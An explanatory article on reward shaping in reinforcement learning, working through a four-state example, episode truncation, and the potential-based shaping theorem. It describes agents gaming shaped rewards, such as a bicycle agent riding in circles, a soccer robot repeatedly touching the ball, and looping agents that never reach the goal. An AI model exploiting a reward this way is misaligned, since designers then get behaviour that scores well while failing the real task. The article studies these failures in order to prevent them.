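# When reward shaping over episodes changes which policy is optimal

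## How an added reward enters what the agent maximises

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It acts in an environment and receives numerical rewards, and a learning algorithm adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. Reward shaping adds extra rewards during training to those that define the task, usually because the task's own rewards come too rarely to learn from. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) gives the example of a robot arm that receives a reward only after it has reached for an object, grasped it and placed it. An arm that starts by moving at random may go a very long time without receiving that reward. A small reward for bringing the hand closer to the object would give it feedback to learn from in the meantime.

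The learning algorithm maximises the total reward, in which extra points count the same as real ones. If a behaviour that is useless for the task earns enough extra points, a perfect learner will settle on it. Whether that happens depends on what earns the extra reward, how often it is given and how the episodes end.

### The task as a decision problem

The standard model of such a task is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the current state and action settle those probabilities, however the agent got there. A policy π is a rule for acting: for each state it gives an action, or a probability for each action. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards that follow,

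G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

so each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ. The value V^π(s) is the return an agent can expect from state s if it follows π, and the action value Q^π(s, a) is the return it can expect if it takes action a in s and follows π afterwards. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value in any state, and an MDP with finitely many states and actions always has at least one. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, states the agent's goal in the same terms: choose the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards.

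A task with four states illustrates all of this. The agent starts in S. One exit from S leads to a side room C, whose only exit leads back to S. The other exit from S leads to a passage M, whose only exit leads to the goal G. Entering G gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, every other move gives 0, and γ is 0.9.

The straight route S, M, G earns 0 on the first step and 1 on the second, so its return is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. An agent that visits C once before going to G earns its 1 on the fourth step, so its return is 0.9³ = 0.729. Two visits reduce the return to about 0.590. An agent that chooses C every time never reaches G, so its return is 0.

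| State | Optimal value V* | Why |
|---|---|---|
| M | 1 | the next step enters G |
| S | 0.9 | one step from M |
| C | 0.81 | one step from S |
| G | 0 | the episode is over |

The agent has a choice only at S. There the action value of going to M is 0.9 and that of going to C is 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, so the optimal policy goes straight to M. A policy that tosses a fair coin at S has a value in between, about 0.756, found by solving V = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.81 × V. "Visit C once, then go to the goal" is not a policy of this kind, because the agent acts differently on its second visit to S and so has to remember its first.

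The detour lowers the return only because of discounting. With γ = 1, an agent could go round fifty times, then walk to the goal, and still have a return of 1. Undiscounted tasks also need extra conditions to be well behaved. Klassen (2016) lists them in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the founding paper about safe shaping. There must be a final state that the agent can never leave and that gives no further reward, and every policy must eventually reach it. The four-state task would break the last condition, because an agent can walk between S and C for ever.

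### Where an episode stops

Training usually proceeds in episodes: the agent starts somewhere, acts until something stops it, and starts again. Two quite different things can stop it.

A terminal state ends the task itself. No reward can follow, so its value is zero, and mathematically it is a state that leads only to itself, with a reward of 0 each time. G is a terminal state. Truncation cuts the episode off, typically at a time limit, in a state where the task could have continued. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), the paper on a widely used software library for training environments, explains the difference with a car race over a fixed number of laps. If the last lap terminates the task, the best driver may cross the line at a speed that would put the car into the wall a moment later, because nothing after the line affects the reward. If the last lap only truncates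 the task, the agent has reason to drive a little slower and more safely, as though the race continued. The library's predecessor, OpenAI Gym, did not clearly distinguish termination from truncation in its signals.

Terminal states and truncations affect learning differently because most algorithms use bootstrapping, which means they update a state's estimated value before the whole return is known. After a move from s to s′ with reward r, they adjust their estimate for s towards the target r + γV̂(s′), where V̂ is their current estimate of the value. If s′ is a terminal state, the target is r alone, but at a truncation the second term should stay. Suppose the four-state task has a time limit of two steps and the agent walks S, C, S. The last move, from C to S, gives a reward of 0. If the code treats the time limit as a terminal state, the target for C is 0. Keeping the second term gives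 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which is the right value once the estimate for S is right. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes switching bootstrapping off at true terminals and leaving it on at time limits as standard practice for algorithms that learn from stored experience.

Not every time limit is a truncation in this sense, though. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, separate tasks that really do last a fixed time from tasks where the limit is only a training device, there to send the agent back to fresh starting points. If the task lasts exactly T steps, the return stops at T, the deadline is a true ending, and the time remaining belongs in the state. Their smallest example has two states. In A the agent can stay, for nothing, or jump to B for a reward of 1. In B it loses 1 on every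 step and cannot leave. The best plan is to stay until the final step and then jump, and an agent with no access to the clock cannot learn it, because A looks the same at every moment. If the limit is only a device, the return runs on past it, and the value of a state s at time t is

V(s) = E[ return up to T + γ^(T−t) V(S_T) ],

where S_T is the state in which the cut-off caught the agent.

A second experiment by Pardo and colleagues shows how much this matters. They trained agents on a small grid with a goal worth 50 in one corner, a goal worth 20 in the opposite corner, a penalty of 1 per move, and a cut-off after three steps. An agent that knew the remaining time learned to go to the nearest goal if it could get there in time and to stand still otherwise. An agent that bootstrapped at the cut-off learned to head for the goal worth 50 from anywhere. A standard agent, which neither knew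 the remaining time nor bootstrapped at the cut-off, headed for the nearest goal even when it couldn't arrive in time, which is optimal for neither version of the task. The team found the same difference in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward. An agent that knew the remaining time learned to throw itself forward at the end, a "photo finish" that would leave it on the floor if the run continued. An agent that bootstrapped at time limits kept hopping for at least a million steps, although it had trained on episodes of only 200.

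In the grid experiment, agents learned different policies depending on how the cut-off was handled, even though there was no shaping reward. Any shaping reward accumulates within the same episodes, so its total also depends on how the cut-off is handled. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) uses "terminal state" for any state in which a sampled run stops, whether because the task ended or because the run reached a step limit.

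### Training on one reward, judging by another

Shaping leaves the states, actions, probabilities and discount factor alone and changes only the reward. Where the task pays R, the agent in training receives

R + λF,

where F is the shaping reward and λ is a number that sets its weight. The designer still judges the result by R. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) draws the line in similar terms, between the true reward and the one a designer supplies for training, and defines the aim of learning by the true one alone.

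Because a return is a sum, the added reward enters it in a very simple way. For any policy π,

shaped value of π = true value of π + λ × (expected discounted sum of F under π).

Whether F changes the optimal policy therefore depends on how much more F one policy collects over a whole episode than another, not on the size of F at any one step. If every policy collected the same total from a given start, even a very large F would not change which policy is optimal. A worse policy overtakes the best one exactly when λ times the extra F it collects is larger than its shortfall in true value. In the four-state task, that shortfall is 0.171 for an agent that visits C once on the way and 0.9 for one that never leaves the loop.

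Shaping rewards come from several places, and they differ in when they pay.

| Source of F | What it pays for | When it pays |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written progress bonus | getting closer to the goal, or reaching a subgoal | on each step that makes progress; for a subgoal, once per episode if the designer rules out repeats |
| Novelty bonus | reaching states the agent has seldom seen | on each step, less as a state grows familiar; some versions pay only for the first visit in an episode |
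| Human feedback | a trainer's approval | after single actions if the trainer watches live; at the end if a model of people's preferences scores the whole attempt |
| Language-model score | a model's judgement of an attempt | at the end for an outcome reward; after each intermediate step for a process reward |

The last column matters because the agent maximises a discounted sum of rewards. With γ = 0.9, an added reward of c on every step forever sums to 10c. A reward given once adds at most c, and one given at the end of an episode adds less the longer the episode takes. For novelty bonuses, it also matters whether visit counts restart with each episode. If they do (an episodic bonus), the bonus returns in full at the start of every episode. If they run through all of training (a lifelong bonus), it fades as the agent learns.

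Not everything called shaping has this additive form. Bahrpeyma reserves the term for methods that keep R in the signal and add to it, and distinguishes these from three related kinds: methods that replace R with a learned or generated reward, methods that spread an existing reward differently over the steps or recompute it for another goal, and methods that leave the reward alone and change something else, such as how actions are chosen. Some familiar techniques can count as shaping or not, depending on how they are used. When developers train a language model on human preferences, the preference model's score commonly replaces the task reward. There is then no separate R, so the question of whether the added term has changed the optimal policy has no clear meaning. If the same score is added to a reward for, say, a correct final answer, it is a shaping reward.

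### A moved optimum and a failed search

Two things can go wrong with R + λF. People easily confuse them because both leave the agent doing badly on R, and either can be called "bias".

In one case, adding shaping rewards changes which policy is optimal. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) describes a learner that converges to a policy that is optimal with the shaping rewards but suboptimal for the original task. The learner has solved the shaped problem correctly, so a better algorithm would just reach the wrong policy sooner. An agent that stopped training halfway may even do better on the original reward R than one that finished.

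In the other case, the optimal policy stays the same, but the learner fails to find it or takes impractically long. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) identified a form of shaping reward that leaves the optimal policies unchanged. It is computed from a number assigned to each state, called the state's potential. But as Wiewiora points out, a poor choice of potentials can still lead to poor learning. More training or better exploration may fix this kind of failure.

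Bahrpeyma organises the theory around the same two questions: when does a solution of the shaped problem also solve the original, and when is the shaped problem easier to solve? The first question has firm answers for certain forms of F. The second has had much less theoretical attention, and its existing answers tend to hold only for particular constructions. A proof that solutions of the shaped problem also solve the original is therefore very little evidence that F makes the problem easier to solve.

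Comparing the returns of two policies under R + λF, one known to be optimal for R and the other learned by the agent, often shows whether the added reward changed the optimum or the learner failed to find it. Suppose an agent trained with some fixed bonus on moves spends its episodes walking between S and C. Its true return is 0 in either case. If the walk has a higher shaped return than the straight route to G, the bonus has changed the optimum and the learner worked correctly. If the straight route has the higher shaped return, the optimum is unchanged and the learner missed it. In larger tasks, a higher shaped return for the R-optimal policy is less conclusive, because the bonus may have changed the optimum and the learner may also have fallen short of the new one.

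## How accumulated bonuses change which policy is best

Suppose the designer of the four-state task pays a bonus b every time the agent enters the side room C, perhaps to encourage exploration. The straight route to the goal never enters C, so its return stays at 0.9. An agent that walks between S and C for ever collects b on its first step, its third, its fifth and so on, for a total of

b + γ²b + γ⁴b + … = b/(1 − 0.81) = b/0.19.

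Looping for ever therefore beats the goal once b/0.19 is more than 0.9, which happens when b exceeds 0.171.

| Behaviour from S | True return | Shaped return, b = 0.1 | Shaped return, b = 0.171 | Shaped return, b = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| One visit to C, then the goal | 0.729 | 0.829 | 0.9 | 0.929 |
| Between S and C for ever | 0 | 0.526 | 0.9 | 1.053 |

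A single visit to C becomes worthwhile at the same value of b as endless looping, because after one lap the agent is back at S with the same choice as before. If one lap is worthwhile, so is the next. As b rises past 0.171, the true return of the optimal policy drops from 0.9 to 0.

The threshold also depends heavily on the discount factor. For this layout it is γ(1 − γ²), which is 0.171 at γ = 0.9 but only about 0.02 at γ = 0.99. At the latter value, an optimal agent never reaches the goal if the bonus is one fiftieth of the goal reward.

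Bonuses can change which policy is optimal when they add up to a positive total around a cycle. A positive reward on every step can also change it by favoring longer episodes, and a negative reward on every step can do so by favoring shorter ones.

### Cycles that pay

The best-known case is Randløv and Alstrøm's *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), in which they trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In a passage that Klassen quotes, they say they first rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It earned reward on the part of each circle that headed towards the goal and lost none on the rest.

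Klassen reduces the problem to a short row of states without discounting, where each move gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 100. If the designer adds 3 to the reward for every forward move, a step forward gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so each pair of steps adds 1 to the total. Repeating the pair enough times yields more than the 100 for reaching the goal, or any larger goal reward. Subtracting 3 for each backward move would remove this gain, which is the idea behind the potentials in the next section.

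Ng, Harada and Russell reported a similar problem with a soccer robot in 1999. Parr (2024) describes the case in the lecture slides *Shaping*. The designer wants goals and adds a reward for getting the ball, but the robot "vibrates" against the ball, touching it repeatedly, and never tries to score. If each touch takes two steps and γ is 0.99, touching the ball forever is worth about 50 times a single touch. A touch reward of more than a fiftieth of the reward for a goal could then make endless touching worth more than scoring.

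These are anecdotes, but Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues reproduced the bicycle problem in a controlled setting in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*. Their agent starts in the top left corner of a 20 × 20 grid, and the original reward comes only at the goal in the bottom right. They added a reward of 1 for every move right or down. With their discount factor of 0.99, alternating right and left moves forever is worth about 50, so even from the square next to the goal, the final step is worth taking only if the goal reward is at least about 49. Over 50 runs of 100 episodes, the agent with the added reward got worse as training went on, because it had found the cycle, and it did worse than an agent without shaping.

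The same team tried an equally naive bonus on cart-pole, where the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. They rewarded pushes in the direction the pole was leaning. This did much less harm, because the task is to keep the episode going for as long as possible, and a cycle that repeatedly earns the bonus also does that. The bonus still changed the optimal policy slightly. A policy that holds the pole perfectly upright is optimal for the original task but collects no bonus, so a policy that lets the pole sway and corrects it has a higher shaped return.

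An agent can also repeat a cycle that earns no further reward. In *Ecological Reinforcement Learning*, Co-Reyes, Sanjeev and colleagues (2020) trained agents to make an axe from wood and metal, with a reward of 100 for each finished axe and a one-time reward of 1 for picking up a resource. One agent repeatedly picked up the metal and dropped it until its 100 steps ran out. Co-Reyes and colleagues present this as bias from the shaping reward. But only the first pick-up was rewarded, and finishing an axe would have earned far more, so the agent seems to have failed to find the optimal policy for its shaped reward. It saw only a small window of the grid and what it was carrying, so it may have been unable to tell whether it had picked up the metal before.

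### Rewards and penalties on every step

The effect of a constant reward depends on whether the episode can end. If a task goes on for ever, adding c to every step adds c/(1 − γ) to the value of every policy, so their ranking stays the same. If an episode ends after T steps, the constant adds c(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ), which can change the ranking because T depends on the policy. *IncentRL* (Wu, Kang and Yin, 2026), a study of penalties that express a designer's preferences, also notes that a constant penalty can favour policies that end early in an episodic task but does not change their ranking in a continuing one.

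In the four-state task, a constant reward of c per step adds 1.9c to the return of the straight route and 10c to that of endless looping. Even though this reward has nothing to do with room C, looping becomes the better policy once c exceeds about 0.111. Parr's version of the bicycle story works the same way. If the designer rewards the agent for staying balanced, and turning towards the goal risks a fall, riding in circles can be optimal because the agent keeps earning the balancing reward.

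A constant penalty is harmless in the four-state task because reaching the goal is the only way to end the episode. Suppose the goal is 100 steps away, γ is 0.99, and the agent can also end the episode at once by stepping off a ledge, with no task reward. The discounted value of reaching the goal is then about 0.37 at the start. The discounted penalties for walking there total about 63 times the per-step penalty, while stepping off incurs it once. A per-step penalty of about 0.006 is enough to make stepping off better.

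Adversarial imitation learning provides experimental evidence for both effects. It trains an agent to copy an expert without any task reward, so it is not shaping in the strict sense, which adds a bonus to the task reward. A classifier called the discriminator estimates the probability D that a state and action came from the expert's demonstrations rather than the agent, and the agent's reward is a function of D. Researchers can change the reward's sign by choosing a different function, because −log(1 − D) is never negative and log D is never positive.

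*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which the expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, while the agent goes back from 2 to 1 once before finishing. The step back earns roughly 0 because the expert never takes it. With γ = 0.99, the expert's route has the higher return only if the reward for the step from 1 to 2 is less than about 2% of the reward for the final step. With the reward −log(1 − D) and a fully trained discriminator, it is about 63%, so the agent that loops back gets a higher return than one that copies the expert exactly.

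*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) extends this to an expert route of any length. Suppose the agent earns r for each expert action and 0 for any other. At the last step, finishing earns r once. Alternating forever between a wrong action and a right one earns γr + γ³r + …, or γr/(1 − γ²). This loop is at least as good as finishing when γ ≥ 1 − γ², which holds for γ of about 0.618 or more. Discount factors used in practice are nearly always higher.

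They then tested the formulas on five small grid tasks. In Empty and DoorKey, only reaching the goal ends the episode. The other three can also end in failure. In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only the red one counts as success. In RedBlueDoors, the agent has to open the red door before the blue one, and opening the blue door ends the episode. In DistShift, touching lava ends the episode. The table gives success rates over three training runs with 20 test episodes each.

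| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D), never negative | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Same formula, D fixed at 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| log D, never positive | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Same formula, D fixed at 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| log D − log(1 − D), either sign | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
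| Discriminator-Actor-Critic | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.76 |

With the positive reward, agents almost never finished, and their episodes ran to the time limit in every task. The rows with D fixed at 0.5 are the most informative, because the reward is the same on every step and carries no information about the expert. With a constant penalty, the agent solves Empty every time, since reaching the goal is the only way to end the episode early. It never succeeds in RedBlueDoors, which is consistent with it opening the blue door at once. In GoToDoor, Jena and colleagues saw the agent head for the nearest door, which is the red one about a quarter of the time.

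The evidence against log D with a working discriminator is weaker. Log D trails the formula that can take either sign by 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12 on the three harder tasks, and three training runs are too few to support firm conclusions about the smaller gaps. Kostrikov and colleagues also caution that the formula that can take either sign gives mostly negative rewards early in training, when the discriminator easily recognises the agent, so agents tend to end episodes early. The five grid tasks are a mild test of that problem because none of them rewards survival for its own sake.

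A positive bias helps when the task is to survive. Kostrikov and colleagues trained the one-legged Hopper robot with D fixed at 0.5 and no demonstrations, and it reached about a third of the expert's score. But on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block as quickly as possible, the positive formula failed completely despite 600 human demonstrations. The arm learned the task with their remedy, Discriminator-Actor-Critic, which learns a reward for the state that follows the end of an episode. The last row of the table shows a limit of this remedy. Jena and colleagues suggest that when an episode can end in several ways, the agent may collect much of the learned reward from the wrong ending.

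### How much true return a bonus can cost

How badly can an added reward mislead a perfect learner? Write J(π) for the true value of a policy from the start and B(π) for its expected discounted shaping total, including the weight λ. Let π* be optimal for J, and let π′ be optimal for J + B. Because π′ is optimal for the sum,

J(π′) + B(π′) ≥ J(π*) + B(π*),

and moving terms across gives

J(π*) − J(π′) ≤ B(π′) − B(π*).

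If the shaping totals of any two policies differ by at most Δ, the policy that is best under the shaped reward falls at most Δ short of the best true return. Wu and colleagues prove this for bounded penalties and describe the argument as standard. They add that a learner whose shaped return is ε below the maximum can lose at most ε more true return.

The bound is tight in the four-state task. With b just above 0.171, an agent that loops forever collects just over 0.9 in bonuses and one that takes the straight route collects none, so Δ is just over 0.9, while the actual loss is 0.9.

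For a bonus between 0 and b on each step, Δ can be as large as b/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, a bonus of at most 0.01 per step can add up to 0.01/0.01 = 1, as much as a goal reward of 1. With γ = 0.999, a bonus of 0.001 per step can reach the same total. If the agent can collect a bonus only once per episode, Δ is no larger than the bonus itself, which is why first-visit bonuses are appealing.

The bound describes the worst case, so a reward with a large Δ may still do no harm. Wu and colleagues tested a penalty that grows with distance from the goal, from about 2.8 at the goal to at most 6.9 far away, multiplied by a weight of 0.01. At γ = 0.99, Δ could be nearly 7. But on a larger version of DoorKey, agents with the penalty succeeded in 98% of episodes after two million training steps, compared with 90.5% without it. A penalty on every step favours ending the episode early, and in DoorKey the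 only way to do that is to reach the goal. The comparison used three training runs per condition, and it cannot separate the benefit of the distance information from that of the constant part of the penalty.

### When a margin makes a bonus harmless

A small bonus cannot change which policy is optimal if the best policy is far enough ahead of the others. Wu and colleagues give a condition for the case where every state has a single best action. In each state, there is a gap between the action values of the best and second-best actions. If the largest possible shaping total is smaller than the smallest of these gaps, the same actions remain optimal. They state the result for penalties, but the proof also works for bonuses.

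In the four-state task, the gap at S is 0.171. A bonus of at most b per step can total at most 10b, so the condition guarantees safety only for b below 0.0171. The real threshold is ten times higher because the condition allows for an agent that delays the goal once and still collects the bonus on every later step. No agent can do that here, since each further visit to C delays the goal again.

Comparing whole policies gives a more precise answer. A finite task has finitely many deterministic policies, which choose one fixed action in each state, and at least one of them is optimal for the shaped reward. If the true value of every suboptimal deterministic policy is below the best by more than Δ, shaping cannot make any of them optimal. From S there are two such policies, with true values of 0.9 and 0, and their shaping totals differ by b/0.19. The condition b/0.19 < 0.9 gives the exact threshold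 of 0.171. This comparison must exclude policies that choose at random, because a policy that enters C once in a million visits to S is almost as good as the best one, and making those entries rarer brings the gap as close to zero as we like.

Either condition requires the designer to know by how much the best policy outperforms the others, and a designer who knows that has usually solved the task already. Ties can also break policy invariance. If two actions both earn a reward of 1, any positive weight on the penalty makes the action with the larger penalty suboptimal. The agent loses no true return, but the set of optimal policies changes.

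Wu and colleagues show that as the weight on a penalty grows without limit, the optimal policies approach those with the lowest total penalty over the whole run. The task reward then matters only for choosing between policies that tie on that total. In their example, with γ = 0.9, one action incurs no penalty now but a penalty of 1 on every later step, for a discounted total of 9. The other incurs a penalty of 1 now and none afterwards. An agent that looked only at the immediate penalty would choose the first action, which is worse.

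### Bonuses that depend only on the state

Some researchers have argued that a bonus cannot change which policies are optimal if it depends only on the state, not the action. Malomgré and Simoens (2025) use such a bonus in *Mixture of Autoencoder Experts Guidance using Unlabeled and Incomplete Data for Exploration*. They train neural networks on states from an expert's demonstrations, and the agent gets a larger bonus in states that resemble the expert's. In an appendix, they offer a proof that such a bonus leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged.

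The proof correctly splits a policy's value into value from the task reward and value from the bonus, so the difference in total value between two policies is the difference in task value plus the difference in bonus value. Two policies can collect very different bonus totals, because actions determine which states the agent visits next. Malomgré and Simoens observe that the bonus value depends only on which states a policy visits, and conclude that the bonus cannot affect the ranking of policies because it does not depend on actions, but nothing in the proof makes the difference in bonus value zero.

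The bonus for C depends only on the state, yet it changes the optimal policy once it exceeds 0.171, so it is a counterexample. In the appendix, the agent earns the bonus for the state it currently occupies, which delays each bonus by one step and raises the threshold to 0.19 but doesn't change the conclusion. Malomgré and Simoens cite Ng, Harada and Russell for their result, but that theorem covers differences between the potentials of successive states, not plain bonuses for being in a state.

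The same appendix contains a second counterexample, with six states in a row. The agent earns a bonus of 1 in each of the first few states, and the last state gives a reward of 10 plus a bonus of 1 and ends the episode. Malomgré and Simoens warn that an agent may oscillate among the early states and never reach the end. With γ = 0.99, the value in their experiments, oscillating between the first two states forever earns a discounted return of 100, while walking to the end earns less than 14. Oscillating is therefore the optimal policy for the reward the agent receives, not a result of poor exploration.

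Something similar may have happened in their experiment with HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The networks detected expert-like states near the start but gave little guidance beyond them, and the agent stayed close to the start. This result alone does not show whether the bonus changed which policy was optimal or the agent failed to find the optimal policy.

Malomgré and Simoens also propose shrinking the bonus towards zero during training. Once its weight reaches zero, the agent trains on the task reward alone, so the original optimal policy is optimal again. This is true of any bonus, whether or not it depends on the action.

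## The form of added reward that never changes the optimum

In the row of states that models the bicycle problem, the forward bonus let an agent gain reward by stepping back and forth. Klassen fixes this by numbering the states 0, 3, 6 and 9 in order of progress and adding to each move's reward the new state's number minus the old one's. A forward move still earns an extra 3, but a backward move now loses 3. With the task's own reward of −1 per move, a step forward and a step back now sum to −2 instead of 1.

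Ng, Harada and Russell turned this idea into a theorem. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, its potential, and let the shaping reward for a move from s to s′ be

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor the agent trains with. The policies that are optimal for R + F are then exactly those that are optimal for R. This is true for any transition probabilities and any task reward, so a designer can rely on it without knowing either.

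The theorem assumes a finite MDP, a γ below 1 and potentials that stay fixed during training. With infinitely many states, the potentials must also be bounded. With γ = 1, the usual conditions for undiscounted tasks apply, and the final state's potential must be 0. Discounted episodic tasks need a similar condition, which the next section covers.

The weight λ on the shaping reward doesn't affect which policy is optimal, because λF is also a potential difference, with potentials λΦ. There is therefore no threshold like the 0.171 above which the side-room bonus became harmful.

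The idea predates its use in reinforcement learning. *Reward Shaping* (2023), a set of course notes, traces it to a 1975 paper by Porteus, who proved a similar result and called it the transformation method.

### Two proofs

One proof adds up the shaping reward along a run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, as does every later term except the last. After T steps the sum is γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). As T grows, γ^T shrinks to zero, which leaves −Φ(s₀). The agent doesn't choose where it starts, so every policy collects the same shaping total. The ranking of policies and the gaps between them therefore stay the same. For example, a policy that falls 0.1 short of the best under R also falls 0.1 short under R + F.

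Bahrpeyma points out that single moves around a cycle can still earn positive shaping rewards, and with discounting a whole lap can too. Suppose the potential is minus the distance to the goal, the agent is 10 steps away, and γ is 0.99. An agent that stands still earns 0.99 × (−10) + 10 = 0.1 on every step, which seems to reward idleness. Over an endless run, the discounted total is 10. An agent that walks straight to the goal also collects exactly 10, only sooner, so which behaviour is better depends only on the task reward.

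The other proof works one state at a time. Optimal action values satisfy the Bellman equation,

Q*(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q*(s′, a′) ],

where the maximum is over the next action a′. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the expectation:

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′)) ].

This is the Bellman equation for the reward R + F, with Q* − Φ in the place of Q*. When γ is below 1, the equation has only one solution, so the shaped action values are

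Q′(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − Φ(s).

All actions in a state shift by the same amount, so the best ones stay best.

The same algebra works with several learners. In *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014) gave each player its own potentials and proved that the game keeps the same Nash equilibria, the combinations of policies in which no player can gain by changing only its own policy.

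The formula for Q′ also suggests an ideal potential, Φ(s) = V*(s), where V*(s) is the optimal value. The average shaped reward for an action is then Q*(s, a) − V*(s), which is 0 for the best action and negative for any worse one. In the four-state task, going from S to M earns 0 and going to C earns −0.171, so an agent that looks only one step ahead chooses correctly. Lu and colleagues note that calculating V* requires a full model of the task, so in practice the potentials are estimates. Klassen describes one from the 1999 experiments, for a grid where each step gives a reward of −1 and a move goes in the intended direction about 80% of the time. The potential is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, which is roughly the expected total reward on the way there.

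### Repairing the side-room bonus

In the four-state task, let Φ(C) = φ and let S, M and G have potential 0. Entering C from S earns an added reward of 0.9 × φ − 0 = 0.9φ, and leaving C earns 0.9 × 0 − φ = −φ. The agent leaves one step after it enters, so the loss is discounted to 0.9φ at the time of entry. The discounted added rewards around the loop therefore sum to zero for any φ.

The repair depends on the factor γ in the formula. Parr mentions that people sometimes omit it in practice and use Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which is correct for an undiscounted task. But if the agent trains with γ = 0.9, it gains φ on entering C and loses φ on leaving one step later. That loss is worth only 0.9φ at the moment of entry, so each loop yields a net gain of 0.1φ.

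| Behaviour from S | True return | Shaped return, φ = 2 | Shaped return, φ = 2, discount left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| One visit to C, then the goal | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.929 |
| Between S and C for ever | 0 | 0 | 1.053 |

An endless loop earns 0.1φ/0.19 in total, which is more than 0.9 once φ exceeds 1.71.

To find the general size of the error, split the faulty reward into two parts:

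Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′).

The part in square brackets is the correct shaping reward and adds −Φ(s₀) for every policy. The rest adds up to

(1 − γ)[Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …],

which depends on the states the agent visits. Leaving out the discount is therefore the same as adding a plain bonus of (1 − γ)Φ(s′) for entering s′. In the four-state task that is a bonus of 0.1φ for entering C, and it reaches the old threshold of 0.171 when φ is 1.71.

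The error still matters when γ is close to 1. Although 1 − γ is then tiny, the agent also gives more weight to distant steps, and the two effects nearly cancel. The weights 1 − γ, (1 − γ)γ, (1 − γ)γ² and so on always sum to 1, so the leftover is a weighted average of the potentials the agent visits. In the four-state task, the threshold for φ is γ(1 + γ), which rises only from 1.71 at γ = 0.9 to 1.97 at γ = 0.99.

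Leaving out the discount is risky even with good potentials. Suppose the designer makes this error but sets every potential to V*. At γ = 0.9, the straight route is still optimal, but its lead over endless looping drops from 0.9 to about 0.15. If the potentials are all 20% too high, endless looping becomes optimal. With the discount included, the same overestimate would leave the optimal policy unchanged.

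### Why no other form is always safe

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. If F is not a potential difference, then for some transition probabilities and task reward, shaping with F makes a suboptimal policy optimal.

Lu and colleagues give a version of the counterexample with three states. From state 1 the agent can go directly to state 3 or get there through state 2. State 3 leads only to itself, and F pays nothing there. The detour collects more shaping reward than the direct route by

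D = F(1, 2) + γF(2, 3) − F(1, 3).

If D were zero for every choice of states 1 and 2, F would be a potential difference, with Φ(s) = −F(s, 3). Since F isn't a potential difference, D must be non-zero for some pair of states. Let the task reward be D/2 for the direct move and zero for every other move. If D is positive, the direct route is better by D/2 under the task reward alone. Shaping raises the detour's return by D relative to the direct route's, so the detour becomes better by D/2. If D is negative, the detour is better under the task reward alone, and the direct route is better after shaping.

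If F gives a constant reward c in state 3, the argument still works once c is subtracted from F everywhere, because a constant is a potential difference with Φ = −c/(1 − γ) in every state.

As Bahrpeyma explains, the converse means only that no other form is guaranteed to be safe for all transition dynamics. A shaping reward of another form can still be harmless in a particular task, because the proof starts with F and then constructs a task in which F changes the optimal policy. For example, a bonus of 0.01 for entering C is harmless in the four-state task, where the threshold is 0.171. The counterexample adds a door from C to M, ends the task at M, and makes the only other reward 0.005 for going directly from S to M. The direct route is optimal without the bonus, but with it the detour through C earns 0.01, compared with 0.005 for the direct route.

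The converse also applies only if F is fixed before the task reward R. For example, setting F = R doubles the task reward and never changes which policy is optimal, even though R is usually not a potential difference. Ng, Harada and Russell list positive scaling as a separate safe change.

### What a designer gains from knowing the task

A designer who knows something about the task may be able to use other shaping rewards safely. How many depends on what the designer knows.

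| What the designer knows | Shaping rewards that are safe |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the transitions or the task reward | potential differences |
| Which transitions are impossible | usually still only potential differences, on the moves that remain |
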